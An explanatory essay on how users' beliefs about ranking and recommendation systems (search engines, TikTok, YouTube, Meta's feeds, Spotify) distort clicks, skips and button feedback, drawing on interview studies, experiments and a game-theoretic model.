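*When Inverse Propensity Scoring does not Work* (2020) proves that neither weighting by position nor the earlier methods designed for trust bias can fully remove that bias. It proposes an *affine* correction, which subtracts as well as multiplies. In the example, dividing the click rate by θ, subtracting b, and dividing the result by a − b recovers the true figures for both pages.

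Swapping results can't determine the values of θ, a and b, because it measures the effects of reading and trust together. Moving page A from first to fourth would cut its click rate from 65% to 18.5%, leaving 28% of its clicks, while page B would keep 37% after the same move. For both pages, the chance of reading the snippet falls by exactly half, and the rest of the loss comes from trust. Because the pages keep different shares of their clicks, no single weight for fourth place is right for both.

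Agarwal and colleagues therefore estimated the values from ordinary search logs for Gmail and Google Drive. Their method estimates which results people read and which were relevant, uses those estimates to update θ, a and b, and repeats. Once people had read a relevant result, they clicked it at nearly the same rate in every position. They clicked irrelevant results much more often near the top, especially in Google Drive.

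The estimates depend on a second model that predicts relevance from features of the query and document. *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* objects to such models because predicting relevance accurately is as hard as the ranking problem, and errors in those predictions can distort the estimates of what people read. In a live Gmail test with roughly 100 million searches for each version, the ranker that accounted for trust raised the click rate by 0.33% compared with one that used weights from random swaps, with a margin of error of 0.28 percentage points. The gain was small, but people searching their own email may recognise the right message wherever it appears and have less need to trust the order.

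### Beliefs that reordering cannot detect

Trust in the ranking is unusually easy to correct for because it shifts nearly everyone's clicks in the same direction. Facebook users who thought that likes changed their feeds might like more posts or fewer, whereas people who trust a search engine click more on high results. A few numbers for each position can therefore describe the effect across millions of people. The engine can also move a page to a different position without changing its content, so a few days of swaps will show the effect without asking users what they believe.

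These methods don't correct for users' beliefs about how a click will affect their later results. Suppose half the people who want to read a page about depression avoid clicking on it because they expect the engine to personalize their future results around the subject. The page's click rate halves in every position. The ratio between positions stays the same, so a swapping experiment doesn't reveal the missing clicks, and the weighted clicks make the page look half as relevant as it is. The engine's operators would have to change what people believe about personalization, or at least measure it, to discover the mistake.

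AI-written answers above the links cause a different problem, because they can satisfy someone who never clicks. The experiments described here used plain lists of links. Schultheiß and colleagues removed everything else from their pages, partly because earlier research found that inserted boxes, such as news or pictures, strongly affect how people look at the ordinary results.

When the results page includes an AI answer, a searcher may click nothing because the answer was right, because they wrongly trusted it, or because the links looked poor. A click on the first link may come from someone who distrusts the answer and wants to check it. Agarwal and colleagues discarded searches without clicks, and a ranker trained that way on today's results pages would learn mainly from people who wanted more than the answer.

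Swapping the links would still measure how their order affects people who read past the answer. An engine could also hide the answer in a random sample of searches to see how many clicks it replaces, but that would not show whether the people who stopped at the answer were right to trust it. To test that, a laboratory study could use questions with known solutions, as the Cornell researchers did, and count how often people accept a wrong answer without opening a link.

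## TikTok, Douyin and Xiaohongshu: watching and skipping to teach the feed

Short-video apps collect feedback almost continuously. TikTok and Douyin, its Chinese version, fill the screen with one video until the user swipes to the next, so the app can record a reaction to everything it shows. Xiaohongshu, also known as RedNote, offers a page of posts to choose from, and passing over a post is also a reaction. Many users have worked this out, and some now watch and skip videos to influence what they are shown later.

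For *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, Li and colleagues interviewed 34 users of these and similar apps, most aged 18 to 25, between December 2022 and April 2023. They found that the usual categories of explicit and implicit feedback did not cover much of what these people did, so they added *intentional implicit feedback*. This is ordinary behaviour, such as skipping a video or watching it to the end, that someone performs on purpose to steer the system. The platform logs it exactly as it would log the same behaviour done without that purpose.

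To steer their feeds, 20 participants ignored or swiped past posts, 19 ran searches, 14 clicked on posts, and 12 stopped using an app for a while or switched to another. One of the 12 got a flood of AI videos after watching a couple about OpenAI, and stayed away until it subsided. Another participant talked loudly about topics near the phone, believing that the app was listening. Only two liked posts to steer their feeds, although liking had been one of the main methods used by the Facebook users interviewed in 2013.

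### What a skip can mean

Li and colleagues begin their paper with an illustrative example, Ariela, a design student whose Douyin feed has become repetitive. She quickly skips videos she usually enjoys, hoping for something different. A preference learner that treats a skip as dislike would get her tastes wrong. The people interviewed for the study mostly described skipping posts that bored them or resembled too many others, but one did something fairly similar to Ariela. When he wanted to change his feed, he spent longer on videos about snowboarding, a new interest, than on badminton, an established one. A system that compared his viewing times might infer that he was losing interest in badminton.

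Some people swiped past posts because they thought a stronger signal would affect other users. One participant believed that if many users marked a post "Not interested", it might not reach the people who needed it, so she just swiped past. Her reluctance to press the button did not show whether she wanted to see more such posts.

The researchers also counted how often participants mentioned each kind of feedback together with each purpose. The table covers the purposes that involved changing the feed. Each participant could contribute several behaviours, so the figures are not numbers of participants.

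| Purpose | Intentional implicit feedback | Explicit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| More relevant posts | 18 | 14 |
| More variety | 24 | 5 |
| Fewer inappropriate posts | 2 | 10 |
| Privacy | 0 | 2 |

People who found a post offensive wanted a button for saying so. Those who wanted variety often had nothing against any particular post, so they had no obvious button to press and mostly searched for something new. This complicates preference learning, because the people who steer the feed through ordinary behaviour are often those whose behaviour least reflects their opinion of the item on the screen.

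The paper also reports that 44 of the 58 mentions of intentional implicit feedback concerned changing the feed, compared with 5 of 105 for ordinary implicit feedback. This contrast is less informative than it looks, because a large gap was almost inevitable once the researchers had defined intentional implicit feedback as behaviour meant to influence recommendations.

### Searches that linger and skips that fail

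Vera and Ghosh (2025), in *They've Over-Emphasized That One Search*, interviewed 14 current and former TikTok users about videos they could not get rid of. One man said posts about antibiotics had stayed in his feed since a friend borrowed his phone to search for a health problem. Another participant described five weeks of videos on a subject after a single search. Some blamed a video that had looped while they were distracted, because they thought TikTok had counted the replays as interest.

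Nine of the 14 tried to remove unwanted videos by scrolling away quickly. They stressed the speed because they believed that TikTok counted every second. Two people blocked keywords. One of them blocked "wedding", "bride" and several related words. Videos with those words disappeared, but wedding videos with other hashtags kept appearing.

Many of these people had come to believe that a search or an accidental replay brought many later videos (a large n, in the notation of the cat example) and that a deliberate skip removed very few. Vera and Ghosh call the second experience *algorithmic persistence*, in which the feed seems not to respond however hard the user tries.

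The study can't show how often skipping fails to remove unwanted videos. The researchers asked applicants to describe content they were actively trying to avoid, so users whose skips had worked had less reason to apply. The researchers also had no viewing logs. Still, one participant deleted her TikTok account because she could not get rid of videos about perfect lifestyles. If others do the same, the users with the strongest objections will be missing from the data TikTok uses to train later versions of its feed.

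### Steering around identity

Some users think TikTok has drawn conclusions about who they are, and they have more at stake in correcting those than in getting rid of an unwanted wedding video. In *Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity*, Karizat, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021) interviewed 15 American users who believed that TikTok suppressed content connected with marginalised groups, on grounds such as race, body size, disability or being LGBTQ. The researchers called this belief the "Identity Strainer Theory". Participants changed their behaviour to make their feeds match how they saw themselves and to resist the suppression they perceived.

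The earlier model leaves out feedback that users give to resist suppression. Someone who follows or shares a creator because they think TikTok is hiding that creator's videos is acting on a dynamics belief about *other people's* feeds, and may not want more of those videos in their own. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024), summarising Karizat and colleagues' findings, notes that some users also interact with particular videos just to find out what the algorithm favours. TikTok could not easily tell such a test from real interest.

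CU Boulder's *CMCI researchers dive into 'dual experience' of LGBTQ users on TikTok* describes 2020 interviews with 16 LGBTQ users who felt that one stray click, or a few seconds too long on the wrong video, could change their feed significantly. One Black student had reached "gay TikTok" but found it almost entirely white. An Indigenous user who followed Indigenous creators also got videos of people appropriating her culture. The resulting paper, *How to Tame "Your" Algorithm* (Simpson, Hamann and Semaan, 2022), concludes that participants enjoyed TikTok but never felt fully in control of it. Simpson told the university that users had to be "constantly vigilant".

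Some teenagers avoid the problem by keeping several accounts. Data & Society's *Strategic Knowledge* (2021) describes one who trained a spare account to show him conservative videos so that he could tell his main account's followers about them. His viewing record on the spare account reflected what he wanted it to show him, so it was a poor guide to his politics.

### A survey of TikTok users

These interviews show that some people steer their feeds, but not how many do. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) reports a survey of 100 American TikTok users, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Nearly 60% said they did something to curate their feeds. Twenty-one per cent made sure to watch what they wanted more of, and 17% used likes, follows and other explicit signals. One respondent was careful to finish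 videos in the "correct" category, even uninteresting ones, and to skip the "wrong" ones. Another pressed "like" on animal videos and comedy they didn't actually like whenever the feed got too dark.

The researchers also asked what people would do if TikTok had a private mode that recorded nothing. This is an imaginary *no-learning condition*, a session in which users believe their actions will not affect later output. About 30% said they would watch differently. Nine would watch things they currently avoid for fear of clogging their feeds, nine would explore more, and ten would watch things they did not want TikTok to associate with them. Some of the last group may care more about embarrassment than about recommendations. The first nine, by their own account, behave like Ariela.

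Another set of questions asked what respondents would watch to get more sport in their feeds. Most chose a video about cutting a beard in one scenario and a video about weight loss in another. More than half explained such choices by gender, saying that beards and sport were both for men. They could be right that TikTok connects the two, since many recommenders use the habits of similar viewers, but the survey couldn't test this. If respondents acted on the belief, their viewing records would suggest an interest in beards that they may not have.

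The 60% figure is a rough guide at best. The respondents were older than typical TikTok users, and they answered questions about curation after being asked to explain why TikTok showed them what it did. They may also have described what they would like to do rather than what they do. To avoid this problem, the music-player experiments, covered later, measured behaviour directly.

### A game between users and a platform

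Haupt and colleagues built a *signalling game* on these habits. In a signalling game, one side knows something, here the user's own tastes, and its actions reveal or disguise that knowledge to the other side. This one has three phases:

1. The platform commits to a policy, which is a rule for turning a viewing record into a recommendation.
2. In the "cold start", the platform shows a new user a mix of videos. The user knows the policy and decides how often to watch each type.
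3. The platform applies its policy, and the user watches the type of video it recommends.

In the cat example, the number of videos that a like brought was a fact about the platform. Here, the effect of watching something depends on the policy, and the best policy depends on how other users behave.

The researchers compare two *equilibria*, situations in which neither side has a reason to change its choice given what it assumes about the other. In a *naive platform equilibrium*, the platform picks its policy assuming that everyone watches exactly what they like, but users actually watch strategically. In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, the platform knows how tastes vary across users, works out how they would respond to each possible policy, and commits to the one with the best result.

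An example with numbers adapted from the paper shows how users can be driven to avoid videos they like. Suppose 55% of users belong to a majority and 45% to a minority. Majority users like every "majority" video, 90% of mainstream videos and no "minority" videos. Minority users like 90% of mainstream videos, 90% of minority videos and no majority videos. Watching a video they like is worth 1, and skipping is worth 0. The first session averages one video, which is equally likely to be any of the three types. The later phase counts for twice as much as a single video, so recommending a type the user likes 90% of the time is worth 2 × 0.9 = 1.8.

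The platform shows minority videos to anyone who has watched a minority video or no videos at all, and majority videos to everyone else.

Under this rule, if a minority user who watches whatever they like happens to watch at least one mainstream video and no minority ones, the platform recommends majority videos, which are worth nothing to them. In the model, views arrive at random with an average of 0.3 for each of the two types, so the chance of this happening is (1 − e^(−0.3)) × e^(−0.3), or about 19%.

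| Platform's rule | What the minority user does | First session | Later phase | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort users by their views | Watches everything they like | 0.60 | 1.45 | 2.05 |
| Sort users by their views | Skips all mainstream videos | 0.30 | 1.80 | 2.10 |
| Recommend mainstream videos to everyone | Watches everything they like | 0.60 | 1.80 | 2.40 |

Under the sorting rule, the user gains 0.05 by skipping mainstream videos, most of which they would have enjoyed. Every other minority user has the same reason to skip them. Once they all do, only majority users watch mainstream videos, so the rule looks sensible to the platform.

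Haupt and colleagues also have minority users watch every minority video they see, including those they dislike, to make their identity clearer. Several survey respondents described doing something similar, but the example doesn't support this strategy. A minority user who skips mainstream videos is already certain to get minority ones, so also watching the ones they dislike lowers their total from 2.10 to 2.07.

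### Why shared goals do not prevent the harm

Haupt and colleagues give the platform in this game exactly the same goals as its users. Minority users still get a payoff of 2.10 when 2.40 is available, so the shortfall can't come from a company's desire for attention or advertising money, which people often blame for bad recommendations.

This happens because the platform treats its logs as a reliable record of what users like. Minority users never watch mainstream videos in the logs, so the platform infers that they don't like them and overlooks the one type of video that would suit almost everybody. A single user can't fix this by watching what they like, since one record among millions won't change the policy, and in the meantime they risk getting the wrong videos. But each user who skips makes the data a little more misleading for everyone else in the group.

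Majority users are also worse off under the sorting rule, with a total of 1.57 compared with 2.43 if everyone gets mainstream videos. The first session is so short that about half of them watch nothing and then get minority videos, which they never like.

A Stackelberg platform would do at least as well as the last row of the table, because it would know that both groups like mainstream videos and that promising to recommend them removes the reason to skip. Haupt and colleagues admit that real platforms would struggle to achieve this, since they have little data free of strategizing. They suggest relying more on explicit feedback, which they think is free of this problem because users don't have to give up a video to press "like". But the respondent in their own survey who pressed "like" on animal videos to escape a dark feed was giving explicit feedback strategically.

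### Three remedies

Haupt and colleagues propose three changes that don't require the platform to know everyone's true tastes.

The platform could give more weight to minority types, for example by training on extra copies of minority users' records. Someone with an ambiguous record would then be more likely to get minority videos and would have less need to prove that they belong to the minority. However, the platform would misclassify more majority users.

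An *automatic incognito mode* would tell users that watching certain videos, such as very popular ones, will not affect their recommendations. In the example, minority users could then watch mainstream videos freely, and the combined logs would show that both groups enjoy them. But Haupt and colleagues warn that even this would remove evidence the platform uses to tell people apart. A minority user who happened to watch no minority videos might now get majority ones, so a better first session would lead to worse recommendations afterwards.

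The third proposal is to *redesign the first session* around videos that people enjoy and that reveal their tastes. These aims tend to conflict because almost everyone likes a mainstream video, so watching one reveals little about the viewer.

### When users are wrong about the policy

The game assumes that users know the platform's policy, which is surely false for TikTok. Haupt and colleagues concede in their conclusion that people respond to their own folk theory of the policy, and that the effects of this are an open question. Extending the worked example a little can give some sense of those effects.

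The minority user loses 0.3 in the first session by skipping mainstream videos, and loses 1.8 later if the feed makes the wrong recommendations. Skipping is therefore the better choice if the user thinks that honest viewing has more than a 0.3 / 1.8, or about one in six, chance of leading to wrong recommendations. The true risk under the sorting rule is 19%, just above that threshold. Someone who puts it at 10% will watch honestly and lose an average of 0.05 compared with skipping.

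In this example, the opposite mistake, needless caution, loses the user six times as much as misplaced trust. Suppose the platform has switched to recommending mainstream videos to everyone, but the user still believes in the old sorting rule. They skip the mainstream videos and end up with 2.10 instead of 2.40.

The mistaken belief could also become true. If most minority users hold it, they will again avoid mainstream videos, and the logs will show this. A platform that retrains on those logs and takes them at face value may go back to sorting users by their views, which would make the belief true. A researcher who then compared users' beliefs with the algorithm would find that the users were well informed.

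Mistaken beliefs also weaken the remedies. Giving more weight to minority types could improve recommendations even for users who never hear about it, but those users would go on skipping. An incognito mode doesn't help people who don't trust it. Li and colleagues interviewed someone who had turned off Xiaohongshu's personalization for privacy and still didn't know "whether it really worked".

### What TikTok's feed responds to

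The best-supported belief is that watching time matters, which fits TikTok's own account of its feed. *When 'For You' Isn't for You*, by Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, likewise describes a feed that starts from implicit signals such as viewing time and gives users less explicit control than services built on friends and follows. An earlier audit by Boeker and Urman (2022), summarised by Vera and Ghosh, used automated accounts and found that follows, likes and the share of each video watched influenced the feed most. So users who swipe quickly are probably right that doing so affects their feed.

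It is unclear how much watching or skipping a video affects the feed. Moraru (2023), in an article updated in November 2026, points out that TikTok still publishes no formula. Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* (2026) reports complaints that unwanted videos keep coming even when people skip them or press "Not interested", a button whose effects the next section examines.

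The belief that a like changes the feed at once looks doubtful. For *Counting How the Seconds Count*, Masood, Kannan and colleagues (2025) collected viewing histories from 100 TikTok users. They used an AI model to convert the picture and sound of some 2.65 million videos into numbers, then measured how much any two videos differed. Two gaming videos, for example, were 28 units apart, while a gaming video and a concert video were about 58 apart. If a like attracts similar videos, the videos shown after it should be closer to the liked video than the ones shown before it.

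The researchers found the reverse across roughly 83,000 likes. The ten videos after a like were on average 4.6 units further from the liked video than the ten before it. When they compared a hundred videos on each side, the difference shrank to 0.35 units. The pattern was the same for shares.

Masood and colleagues conclude that likes and shares influence later recommendations very little, which goes further than their data allow. As they suggest, people may be more inclined to like a video after a run of similar ones. The run would have ended eventually anyway, so later videos could become less similar even if the like slowed that change. A fairer test would compare similar runs with and without a like. The participants also watched about 332 videos a day, so a hundred videos is less than a third of a day's viewing, and an effect that took a week to build up would not appear. The results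 are evidence against an immediate jump but don't rule out the slower influence that Boeker and Urman found.

None of this tests the belief that a single search can take over a feed for weeks. The TikTok histories also predate the change of ownership of TikTok's American business and the new terms of service of January 2026. Douyin and Xiaohongshu may work differently from TikTok.

Masood and colleagues also sorted the videos into 100 groups by content and looked at the five groups on which each user spent the most time each day. On average, about four of the five changed from one day to the next. This helps explain why people find it so hard to learn for themselves how the feed responds to them. Someone who skips every cooking video on Monday and sees fewer on Tuesday will naturally credit the skipping, but there is a good chance that the number would have fallen anyway.

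## Feed controls: YouTube's buttons and Meta's typed instructions

Users have as much trouble telling whether a "Not interested" button works as whether skipping does. But researchers can test a button more easily than a skip, because they can give some people a button that does nothing.

### Mozilla's placebo button

Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, ran such a test on YouTube from December 2021 to June 2022. It wanted to know whether YouTube's controls, like the buttons at some pedestrian crossings, had no effect. Volunteers installed a browser extension called RegretsReporter, which added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos and recommendations.

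In Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, the extension randomly assigned people to different versions of the button. Depending on the version, pressing it sent YouTube a "Dislike", a "Not interested", a "Don't recommend channel", a request to remove the video from the watch history or, for a control group, nothing. Everyone with the button saw the same label, so differences between these groups should come from the signals rather than from what people expected the button to do.

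Of the 22,722 participants, 6,147 rejected at least one video, and those who did rejected about five on average. Mozilla paired every rejected video with each later recommendation and counted a "bad recommendation" when the two were too similar. For example, one person rejected a list of scary film endings and later got a list of scary opening scenes from the same channel. Research assistants judged 44,434 pairs, and Mozilla used a model trained on their judgements to classify the rest of the 163 million pairs.

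Mozilla's *Does this button work?* reports that "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations, removing a video from the history prevented 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%. Tubefilter (2022) gives some of the underlying rates of bad recommendations: 39% in the control group, 35% for "Dislike" and "Not interested", and 28% for removal from the history. Tubefilter describes these as percentages of participants, but Mozilla calculated them as percentages of video pairs.

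The 39% figure makes YouTube look much worse than it was. For most of the study, the assistants judged pairs that a model had picked to cover a wide range of likely similarity, so close matches were far more common than in ordinary use. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* reports a control-group rate of about 2.3% across all recommendations, which means about 23 in 1,000 would resemble a rejected video. If "Not interested" prevented 11% of those, about 20 would remain, and few people would notice the difference.

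For *‘Nothing changed’*, Mozilla also surveyed 2,757 people who had installed the RegretsReporter extension. Among those who mentioned using YouTube's controls, 39.3% felt that their recommendations had not changed, 27.6% felt that they had, and 23.0% described mixed results. Nearly a quarter of the mixed group said that unwanted videos went away and then gradually came back. People who install RegretsReporter probably have more complaints than most, so these percentages don't describe YouTube's users in general.

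In its summary, Mozilla tells people who see no effect that they are right, which is a little too strong because all four controls had some effect. After participants sent "Don't recommend channel" feedback, about 0.1% of later recommendations came from the rejected channel, compared with 0.4% in the control group. It is therefore wrong to believe either that this control does nothing or that it always works.

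### Forty presses by a simulated user

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, judged "Not interested" much more favourably. In August 2022 they ran 139 simulated users, which were programs operating real YouTube accounts. Each program watched 40 videos, for up to 30 minutes each, on one of four topics (the alt-right, antitheism, the American political left or the American political right). It then tried one method to remove the topic from its recommendations, repeating it 40 times.

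The researchers recorded the top ten recommendations on the homepage and beside a playing video, before and after each phase. Among the accounts that used "Not interested", antitheist videos fell from 42% of homepage recommendations to 2%, and left-wing videos fell from 28% to 10%. Each topic had only five accounts with ten recommendations each, so the number of antitheist videos fell from 21 to one. The average fall across the four topics was 88%. None of the methods had a statistically significant effect on the recommendations beside a playing video.

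Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American adults who used YouTube and adjusted the results for age and gender. Respondents said whether they knew about each control, and those who had used it on unwanted recommendations rated how well it worked. The table shows their answers beside the two measurements.

| Control | Bad recommendations prevented (Mozilla) | Fall in the topic's share of the homepage (Liu and colleagues) | Adults who knew of it | Users' rating out of 5 |
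|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not interested | 11% | 88% | 56% | 3.4 |
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% | 35% | 4.1 |
| Remove from history | 29% | 77% | 51% | 3.8 |
| Dislike a watched video | 12% | 45% | 94% | 2.5 |

Liu and colleagues point out that users rated "Don't recommend channel" above "Not interested", contrary to the results from the simulated accounts. But the users' ranking is close to Mozilla's, which has the same two controls at the top in the same order. So whether these users were misinformed depends on which experiment better reflects how YouTube responds to people like them.

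### Why the two studies disagree

The number of presses probably explains much of the gap. Mozilla's participants rejected about five videos each over several months, on whatever subjects annoyed them, while a simulated user could press the button up to 40 times on one subject within a few hours. Suppose each press removed 11% of the unwanted videos that remained. After 18 presses, 0.89^18, or about 12%, would be left, a fall of 88%. Neither study tested whether presses compound this way, but if they do, a button that has little effect when pressed once could remove most unwanted videos when pressed repeatedly.

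Real people also kept watching YouTube between presses, and some surely watched more of what they had rejected. The simulated users in the "Not interested" group only pressed the button and reloaded the homepage. Liu and colleagues see the uncontrolled viewing as a possible source of error in Mozilla's experiment. But random assignment should have made such habits about equally common in every group, so Mozilla's figures are still reasonable estimates of what a press does when people keep watching as usual. The simulated accounts better estimate what a press can do when no other behaviour contradicts it.

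The studies also counted different things. Liu and colleagues counted any video from a channel devoted to the topic, while Mozilla looked for videos similar to the rejected one. Mozilla concedes that it isn't clear one press should suppress a whole subject. Someone who rejects a badly made cooking video may be happy to see a good one, but Mozilla could count that recommendation as a failure of the button. Mozilla's overall rates also combine the homepage with the sidebar beside a playing video, and in both studies the controls were less effective in the sidebar.

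The studies also used different baselines. Liu and colleagues compared each account with itself before the button presses, whereas Mozilla compared people with a control group. This difference doesn't explain why Liu and colleagues found the larger effect. In simulated accounts that only reloaded the homepage, the topic's share rose by an average of 32%, so comparing the "Not interested" accounts with those would have made the button's measured effect even larger.

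### Mistaken beliefs about a button

The choice model from the first section shows how users' beliefs about a button affect how often they press it. Suppose that finding "Not interested" in a menu is worth −2 to a user, and that each later video on the unwanted subject is worth −0.3. The three users below dislike the subject equally.

| What the user believes a press does | V | Chance of a press |
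|---|---|---|
| Removes no later videos | −2 | 12% |
| Removes one later video | −2 + 0.3 = −1.7 | 15% |
| Removes ten later videos | −2 + 3 = 1 | 73% |

If pressing the button removes only one video, the sceptic in the top row behaves almost exactly like a well-informed user. If it removes ten, the sceptic usually puts up with ten videos that one press would have prevented. A preference learner that treats not pressing as contentment will estimate that the sceptic minds the subject much less than the person in the bottom row does.

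Many people who never press the button don't know it exists, so they have no beliefs about it. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, 44% of respondents had not heard of "Not interested". Among those who knew about it and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it. If people who received unwanted recommendations were about as likely to know about the button as respondents overall, more than half of them had never pressed it.

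The effort required also affects how much feedback people give. Rejecting a recommendation took at least two clicks in YouTube's own menus and one with Mozilla's button. When the people who gave the most feedback were left out, participants with the button sent 50 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 23 for a group without it. People using the menus apparently made only about half the objections they would have made with a single click.

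The opposite mistake is to trust a button that hardly works. In one case that Mozilla followed, a viewer used "Remove from history" on a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough for lunch, and similar medical stories were still appearing three months later. A viewer who thinks one press was enough has no reason to try "Don't recommend channel", which worked better in Mozilla's experiment, or to avoid similar videos that interest them. If they keep watching, the log will contain one objection followed by a series of views, and a system that gives more weight to viewing will treat the subject as one the viewer likes.

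But trust in a button can also make ordinary clicks more informative. Someone who expects "Not interested" to limit recommendations on a subject can watch what they enjoy without worrying about what YouTube will recommend next. Some of Mozilla's respondents lacked that trust and avoided videos they wanted to see, including one who feared getting "politically extreme recommendations". If a company made its buttons reliable and users believed in them, fewer users would need to choose videos to steer their recommendations, and the company would get a more accurate record of what they like.

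### Asking in words

Pressing "Not interested" doesn't give a reason. The user may dislike the subject or the presenter, or may have already seen the video. Since 2022, Facebook has offered buttons for seeing more or less of a kind of post. They were originally called "Show more" and "Show less", according to Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022), and are now "Interested" and "Not interested". Meta has since added controls that let people describe what they want in words.

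On Threads, Meta's text-based social network, a user can write a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and asks for more or less of something. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) says the request adjusts the feed for three days. Other people can repost the request to apply it to their own feeds.

Instagram's version, "Your Algorithm", arrived for Reels in December 2025 and for the main feed and Explore page in June 2026 (Сизов, 2026, *Facebook надає користувачам більше контролю над своїм алгоритмом*). Users see a list of topics that Meta's AI has inferred from their recent activity, and they can remove topics, add new ones or name things they want to see less of. The reporter who tried it for Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* was surprised by how quickly the recommendations seemed to adjust, though the system mislabelled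 a skiing clip as snowboarding.

Facebook introduced its own "Your Algorithm" on 13 October 2026, with a chatbot prompt where people can type requests. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that Facebook may also ask follow-up questions after someone presses "Interested" or "Not interested". Meta says that recommendations then "update in real time".

Meta still uses the older behavioural signals alongside these requests. Its *Facebook Reels AI system* lists signals that may affect which Reels people see, including how well a video matches what they tend to interact with. Postoria's *Facebook's Your Algorithm* (2026), a guide for marketers, explains that language models interpret the typed feedback alongside viewing and engagement. It adds that Meta's October announcement gave no formula for weighting the stated preferences.

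Meta's engineers explained on 10 November that a newly added interest gets extra weight for a limited period, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*. This could confuse people whose behaviour conflicts with their requests. If someone adds chess to their interests but swipes past most of the chess videos, the extra weight may keep chess in the feed at first, and the swipes may push it out when that weight runs out. The user could easily conclude that Facebook had ignored the request, when it had followed it for a while.

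Threads at least tells people how long a request lasts, but they may forget. Meta suggests asking for fewer posts about a television show the user hasn't caught up on. Someone who thinks the request is permanent and needs a week to finish the series may see spoilers on the fourth day, after the request has expired.

### What people say they want and what they click

People may ask for one thing and click on another, even when they know exactly how a feed works. Researchers distinguish *stated preferences*, which are what people say they want, from *revealed preferences*, which are what their behaviour suggests they want. When the two differ, a company that receives both typed instructions and clicks has to decide which to follow.

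Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, studied 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who got news from social media. The participants said they wanted high-quality information but often engaged with posts from sources that the news-rating service NewsGuard considered unreliable. When asked to put together a news feed for an imaginary person, they chose better sources and found the result more satisfying than a feed designed to maximise engagement.

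This is reasonable evidence that people can recognise a better feed than the one their clicks would produce. It is weaker evidence that they would enjoy using it, since people give up nothing by choosing serious news for an imaginary person. The sample also can't show how common the gap is, because the researchers excluded people without one.

The participants blamed the gap on algorithms that put engagement before quality. That is also a folk theory, and a rather flattering one, since it holds the feed responsible for what they clicked. It is probably partly true, but people can also click on a silly headline because they are bored, and teaching them how the algorithm works wouldn't prevent such impulsive clicks.

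In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested a browser extension of the same name, designed to hold people to what they say they want to see on YouTube Shorts, YouTube's short-video feed. Users describe what they want to see more of or avoid, and the extension occasionally interrupts to check whether a video fits the description or to suggest a new preference. For example, if someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, it might suggest avoiding such clips.

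The researchers split 15 people into two groups for ten days. One group used the full system. The other used a simpler version that let them write down preferences, but they had to remember to update them and to start the process that adjusted the feed. People with the full system refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times for people with the simpler version, some of whom forgot that it existed. Users wanted to see 49.3% of the content in their feeds with the full system, compared with 20.3% with the simpler version.

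The full-system group also spent 58.7% of their viewing time on wanted content, compared with 21.0%. So their behaviour moved closer to their stated preferences when the feed offered more of what they had asked for. The study was small and short, and the reminders may have changed what people chose to watch as well as what the feed showed them. But it suggests that the gap between stated and revealed preferences depends partly on the feed.

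Compass inserts and removes some videos directly, and it also steers YouTube's recommender by simulating engagement with videos that match the user's preferences. This simulated engagement is intentional implicit feedback performed by software. It may lead YouTube to recommend what the person wants, but YouTube's logs then contain reactions the person never had. If many people used such a tool, a company that trained on the logs would partly be learning from the tool's interpretation of what users wrote.

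### New beliefs about typed requests

Typed instructions solve one problem that buttons can't. The user in the cat example, who expects a like to bring ten more cat videos, could press "like" and also type a request for no more cats. If they trusted the request to cancel the effect of the like, they would press "like" 62% of the time, as a naive user would, instead of 38%.

That depends on what they believe about the request. If they thought it would stop only half of the ten extra videos, V would be 0.5 − 5 × 0.1 = 0, and they would press "like" 50% of the time. The text box would reduce the distortion without removing it. In addition to a belief about what a like does, they would now need one about how the system weighs requests against likes.

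The system may also interpret people's words more broadly or narrowly than they intended. The skiing clip labelled as snowboarding is a harmless example, but it was more frustrating for the TikTok user who blocked "wedding" and "bride" and kept getting wedding videos. A language model can probably recognise a wedding video without the right hashtag, but the user still has to guess how broadly it will interpret the request. Someone who asks for less politics, for example, may not expect to lose local news about a school closure.

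"Dear Algo" requests on Threads are public. A person who wants fewer posts about alcohol or pregnancy may not want to announce it, so the lack of a request is poor evidence that they are content with their feed. Someone might also repost another user's request as a joke or to show support, with little interest in having the same feed.

Some users may exaggerate if they expect the system to follow their requests only partly. Suppose someone wants sport to rise from 10% of their feed to 20%, but believes the system will make only half of any change they request. They will ask for 30%. If the system follows the request in full, they will get too much sport and ask for less, which a preference learner will treat as a change of taste.

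## Two music-player experiments that changed what listeners believed

Most people in the studies so far already held their beliefs before the research began. Someone who thinks one like will fill their feed with similar posts may also use the app more than someone who doesn't, or have different tastes, so comparing the two can't isolate the effect of the belief. Two experiments with music players avoided this problem by randomly assigning what each listener learned about the system. One gave listeners different descriptions of a player that chose its songs at random, and the other taught some listeners how a working recommender chose songs.

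### What Spotify listeners believe

Ridley, in *Informing Algorithmic Literacy Through User Folk Theories*, surveyed and interviewed 19 Spotify users in Canada and the United States. Almost all (95%) thought their listening was a very important influence on their recommendations, and 68% thought the same of pressing the heart button. They disagreed about how much control this gave them. Some believed that Spotify simply followed their signals, while others believed that it pursued its own aims and that they could do nothing about it. In the notation of the cat example, n is large for the first group and close to zero for the second, so a heart from each would mean something different.

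Some of their beliefs were wrong. More than half thought that algorithms alone chose the recommendations, although people at Spotify also play a part. About a third thought that their feelings while listening were an important signal, but Spotify says that it does not collect or infer emotions.

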